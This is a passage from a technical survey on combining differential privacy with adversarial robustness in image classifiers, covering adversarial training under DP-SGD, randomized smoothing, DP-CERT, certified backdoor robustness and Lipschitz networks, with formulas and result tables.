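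Writing xᵢʲ for copy j of record i, the update is

Δθ = −(η/B) · (Σᵢ clip_C[(1/K) · Σⱼ ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢʲ, yᵢ)] + σCξ).

One record can shift the sum by at most C no matter how many copies there are, so extra copies use none of the privacy budget.

The copies can be adversarial examples. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* warned that training on adversarial examples made from private images can reveal that those images were used in training. In this procedure, however, the adversarial copies affect the weights only through the clipped average. The attack that generates an image's copies can use the current weights, because the privacy analysis of DP-SGD already allows the trainer to publish the weights after every step. But the copies of a record must not depend on the other records in the batch. This is one reason to avoid batch normalisation, which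 rescales each image's activations using the rest of the batch.

If the trainer replaces each image with one adversarial version, DP-SGD clips that version's gradient directly, with no averaging. This again adds no privacy loss. It still takes extra computation, and Cresswell lists time and memory among the reasons the two methods conflict in practice.

Averaging also makes the gradient less erratic. De and colleagues found that one random crop or mirror image per record lowered accuracy under DP, but 16 copies raised the validation accuracy of their 40-layer CIFAR-10 network from 71.2% to 78.4% at ε = 8. They did not test the network against attacks. *Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model* (2025) used up to 128 copies per image to fine-tune an image generator on photographs of flowers, but the private models failed to converge, and acceptable pictures required extremely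 high values of ε.

### The remaining cost of adversarial training under DP

Hayes and colleagues worked out how DP and adversarial training each slow down a linear classifier. In their model, a boundary exists that separates the two classes with a margin a, so every example lies at least a distance a from it. After t steps of gradient descent with a small learning rate η, the main part of their upper limit on the ordinary training loss is about

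(1/(tη)) · ((log t / a)² + 1).

Adversarial training replaces the margin a with a − γ, because the attacker can move every example γ closer to the boundary. If γ is half the margin, the squared term quadruples. DP adds dν² inside the outer bracket, where d is the number of inputs and ν is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the gradient. It also adds ηdν², which does not shrink with longer training.

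When both methods are used, the limit includes both changes, and their only interaction lowers it slightly, so in this model the difficulties add up rather than multiply. Hayes and colleagues stress that their limits are not tight. Their example has 10 inputs, ν = 0.25 and η = 0.1, which gives a permanent term of about 0.06. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the term would be 4.9, seven times the loss of a classifier that gives both classes equal probability, so the limit is uninformative at that size.

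They also trained small convolutional networks on MNIST. The private ones had ε = 3.8 and C = 1, and adversarial training used 40 PGD steps with γ = 0.3. The table gives accuracy on unmodified test images.

| | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without DP | 99.03% | 99.20% |
| With DP | 96.10% | 94.43% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 1.7 points with DP but did not lower it without DP. Under a 100-step PGD attack, it improved robust accuracy in both cases, but slightly less with DP. As the theory predicts, the difference was larger on CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many inputs. Hayes and colleagues report only PGD results, which gradient masking could have affected.

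They trace part of the difficulty to the curvature of the loss. At the best weights θ of the linear model, the greatest curvature of the adversarial loss is γ/(2‖θ‖). Stronger attacks during training therefore sharpen the loss, as does a small clipping norm, because it keeps ‖θ‖ small. In 2,500 logistic regressions on MNIST with clipping but no noise, sharper solutions tended to be less accurate on test images.

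Without noise, a large C does no harm, so this result is not a reason to go against the usual advice and choose a large C. In the matching 2,500 private runs, ε varied instead of C. Wu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that DP makes decision boundaries less smooth, but the curvature in it describes how the loss changes with the weights, not how a boundary bends between images.

Bu and Zhang give the clearest figures for how much performance adversarially trained models lose when privacy is added. In their CIFAR-10 set-up, which has a single trainable layer, they trained against attacks with γ = 2/255 and tested with 20 steps of PGD. Each "gain" column gives the change in percentage points relative to a network tuned only for robustness.

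| γ | Private, ε = 2 | Gain | Ordinary | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.46% | +0.8 | 93.42% | −0.9 |
| 2/255 | 83.83% | +2.8 | 89.07% | +9.3 |
| 4/255 | 75.56% | +6.7 | 83.07% | +29.5 |
| 8/255 | 53.61% | +14.0 | 66.99% | +58.9 |
| 16/255 | 8.05% | +6.9 | 20.67% | +20.7 |

With tuning alone, the private network was 15 points ahead at γ = 4/255. After adversarial training, it was 7.5 points behind at 4/255 and 13.4 points behind at 8/255, although the gap was only 3 points without an attack. Loosening the privacy budget to ε = 8 raised the private network's accuracy at 8/255 to just 57.84%. Private networks therefore compare favourably with ordinary ones only when the ordinary ones are undefended.

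Privacy reduced accuracy much less under Euclidean attacks. After adversarial training with γ = 0.25, the private network at ε = 2 was 2.5 points less accurate than the ordinary one against attacks of that size, and about one point less accurate at γ = 0.5 and 1. At γ = 1, however, its accuracy was 38.57%, compared with 46.30% for the private network that was only tuned. Engineers with limited computing power could reasonably try tuning first.

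For all these figures, it is unclear whether the attack changed pixels or precomputed features. Adversarial training under DP-SGD keeps the full privacy guarantee, but the evidence that it produces robust models depends on the quality of the attacks used to test them.

### Randomized smoothing

A certificate removes the dependence on particular attacks. Randomized smoothing, the successor to PixelDP's averaging over noise, can certify any classifier f. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy version and returns the most frequent answer. Let ω be the standard deviation of this noise, p_A the probability of the most frequent class and p_B that of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer stays the same for every Euclidean change shorter than

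R = (ω/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With ω = 0.25 and only two classes in contention, a radius of 0.25 requires the winner to have a probability of at least 84%. At 90%, the radius is 0.32.

Like PixelDP, the method estimates these probabilities from samples, and it uses a lower confidence limit for p_A. If f gives the same answer on all of 1,000 noisy versions and the permitted risk of a false certificate is 0.1%, this limit is 99.3%, and the radius cannot exceed 0.62 at ω = 0.25. More samples raise the maximum radius but make each prediction slower.

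Smoothing a private network is post-processing, so it uses none of the privacy budget, but the certificate is useful only if the network can classify noisy images. At ω = 0.25, the noise on an MNIST image has a typical ℓ2 norm of 7, close to that of the digit itself. A network trained only on clean digits will often misclassify such an image.

### DP-CERT

Wu and colleagues combined smoothing with De and colleagues' averaging in a method called DP-CERT. For each training record, they make noisy or adversarial copies, include the original, average all the gradients and then clip once. They tested four versions:

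- DP-Gaussian uses copies with Gaussian noise and nothing else.
- DP-SmoothAdv searches for a nearby image that raises the loss of the smoothed classifier, and trains on that.
- DP-Stability uses Gaussian copies and adds a penalty when the predicted probabilities for a copy differ from those for the original.
- DP-MACER uses Gaussian copies and adds a term that rewards a larger certified radius.

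The extra terms do not affect privacy, because each one depends on a single record and enters its gradient before clipping.

The next table compares these methods with ordinary training and plain DP-SGD. "Clean" is accuracy without an attack or smoothing. "Certified" is certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.25 after smoothing with ω = 0.25. All private networks have ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Wu and colleagues trained a four-layer network from scratch for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

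| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, certified | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 83.6% | 89.3% | 55.5% | 94.8% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 98.1% | 88.3% | 85.9% | 53.2% | 89.7% | 3.3% |
| DP-Gaussian | 98.1% | 95.7% | 84.8% | 75.8% | 87.6% | 41.8% |
| DP-SmoothAdv | 98.1% | 96.0% | 84.0% | 75.9% | 87.9% | 44.3% |
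| DP-Stability | 97.9% | 95.9% | 84.2% | 75.7% | 88.5% | 41.6% |
| DP-MACER | 98.1% | 95.6% | 84.8% | 75.8% | 87.5% | 41.7% |

On MNIST, plain DP-SGD had a certified accuracy 4.7 points higher than ordinary training, and 18 points higher with ω = 0.5 (50.0% against 31.8%). On Fashion-MNIST it was slightly lower. On CIFAR-10 neither method's certified accuracy means much, because a classifier that gave every image the same label would be certified on 10% of them.

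Training on noisy copies affected certified accuracy far more than the choice between DP-SGD and ordinary training did. It raised DP-SGD's certified accuracy by 7 points on MNIST, 23 on Fashion-MNIST and 38 on CIFAR-10, and lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points or less. The ordinary networks in the table were trained without noisy copies, so their lower certified accuracy does not show that DP helps, and the table cannot show how much DP reduces certified accuracy.

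The elaborate versions barely outperformed DP-Gaussian, except that DP-SmoothAdv led by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, and that lead disappeared at higher noise levels. Wu and colleagues advise against DP-SmoothAdv because its attacks slow down training. They recommend DP-Gaussian for training from scratch and DP-Stability for fine-tuning. DP-Stability had the highest clean accuracy of the four on CIFAR-10. The number of copies made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, so one or a few should be enough. Using one copy plus the original requires computing two gradients per record instead of one.

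On MNIST, raising ω from 0.25 to 1 increased DP-Gaussian's average certified radius from 0.74 to 1.26, but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 95.7% to 85.6% and its clean accuracy from 98.1% to 96.3%. Wu and colleagues measured clean accuracy without smoothing, so it may overstate the smoothed classifier's accuracy in use.

DP-CERT is simpler than its predecessors, which required extra network components such as an autoencoder or a separate denoiser. It also did better on CIFAR-10, where Wu and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 2.5 times that of TransDenoiser, the best earlier method. They took the earlier methods' results from the TransDenoiser paper, which used a different pretrained network, so DP-CERT may not account for the whole improvement.

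DP-CERT provides DP for the training records and a robustness certificate for each prediction, which holds with high probability. Each certified prediction requires many runs of the network. The certified distances are also short. A Euclidean radius of 0.25 on MNIST covers a change of only about 0.009 to every pixel, while the PGD attacks on private MNIST networks used changes of 0.1 and more.

### Extending the certificate to the training data

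A DP-CERT certificate assumes that the attacker leaves the training data alone. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* covers changes to both by treating DP-SGD training and noisy classification as one random procedure. For each ε, let δ(ε) be the smallest δ for which the DP inequality holds between the original data and anything the attacker could turn them into. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top two classes, the answer cannot change when

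max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p_A − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1.

For example, with two classes and δ(0.5) = 0, a probability above 82% for the winning class is enough. Using the whole curve δ(ε) instead of a single pair gives a tighter certificate. The same paper demonstrates such certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The probabilities here include the randomness of training, so estimating them means training many networks. Each run on the same private records uses more of the privacy budget. A certificate of this kind therefore does not come with the privacy guarantee of a single DP-SGD run, and its privacy guarantee would have to count the budget used by all the runs.

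*Robust Privacy* (2026) uses randomized smoothing to protect the privacy of users who query the model. If the prediction is the same for every input within a radius R, someone who sees only the prediction cannot tell which of those inputs the user submitted. The training records remain unprotected unless the model was also trained with DP.

### Lipschitz networks without clipping

Béthune and colleagues get a robustness certificate from the network's design instead of from noise at prediction time. A network is ℓ-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance r moves its vector of scores by at most ℓr. If the highest score exceeds the second-highest by a gap G, no Euclidean change shorter than

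G / (ℓ√2)

can alter the answer. For ℓ = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.35. This certificate is exact and takes a single run of the network, whereas smoothing takes many runs and has a small chance of error.

The same constraint makes clipping unnecessary. For a layer that multiplies its input z by a matrix of weights, the length of the weight gradient is at most the length of z times the length of the gradient arriving from the layers above. Béthune and colleagues limit both:

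1. They fix a maximum length X₀ for the input image. A 1-Lipschitz layer that maps zero to zero cannot lengthen a vector, so without constant terms no layer receives an input longer than X₀.
2. They calculate the largest possible gradient of the loss with respect to the scores and pass this limit backwards. The 1-Lipschitz layers cannot lengthen it either.
3. They multiply the two limits to obtain a maximum gradient length for each layer, and add noise in proportion to it.
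4. After each update, they rescale the weights so that every layer remains 1-Lipschitz. This is post-processing and costs no privacy.

Each layer's Lipschitz constant must be close to 1. If each of ten layers could double the length of a vector, the limit on gradient length would be about a thousand times as high, and the noise would grow by the same factor. If each layer halved the length, almost no signal would get through. Béthune and colleagues therefore prefer layers that preserve the length of gradients exactly, though these are hard to build for convolutions.

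A fixed limit can still require too much noise. The cross-entropy loss has a gradient of length at most √2 with respect to the scores, so with X₀ = 9 the limit for a layer stays at about 12.7 throughout training, even though real gradients usually shrink as the network learns. One remedy is to clip the gradient at the scores, which takes much less computation than clipping the gradient of all the weights because there is only one score per class.

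Béthune and colleagues compared the method with ordinary DP-SGD on nine tabular datasets. They measured AUROC, the probability (here as a percentage) that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The two methods scored within about one point of each other on seven datasets. The Lipschitz network was 7.8 points worse on one of the others and 8.3 points better on the other. Béthune and colleagues also plotted accuracy, privacy and certified radius against one another on CIFAR-10. They concluded, contrary to Song and colleagues, that privacy and robust decisions need not conflict. The two findings are compatible, though, because Song and colleagues tested defences without DP.

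Béthune and colleagues shuffled the data in each epoch but calculated ε as if they had drawn every batch independently at random, which gives a lower value. They describe this as standard practice, but the stated ε is not strictly proven for the training they ran. They also did not count the privacy lost in searching for good settings.

Researchers disagree about how much the Lipschitz constraint reduces accuracy. Béthune and colleagues say that 1-Lipschitz networks are as expressive as conventional ones for classification. *StraightDP* (2026), which trains image-generating transformers with DP, refers to a documented loss of expressiveness and notes that the usual attention mechanism in transformers is not Lipschitz. Both can be true if a Lipschitz network can represent any classification in principle but must be larger or need more training to do so.

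*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks, notes that Béthune and colleagues' privacy guarantee comes from the Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights. Robustness depends on the constant with respect to the input, so a method can keep one benefit without the other. StraightDP does this by limiting the size of activations throughout the network but not how fast they change. This limit alone improved private training, with larger gains at higher noise, but it provides no certificate against adversarial examples.
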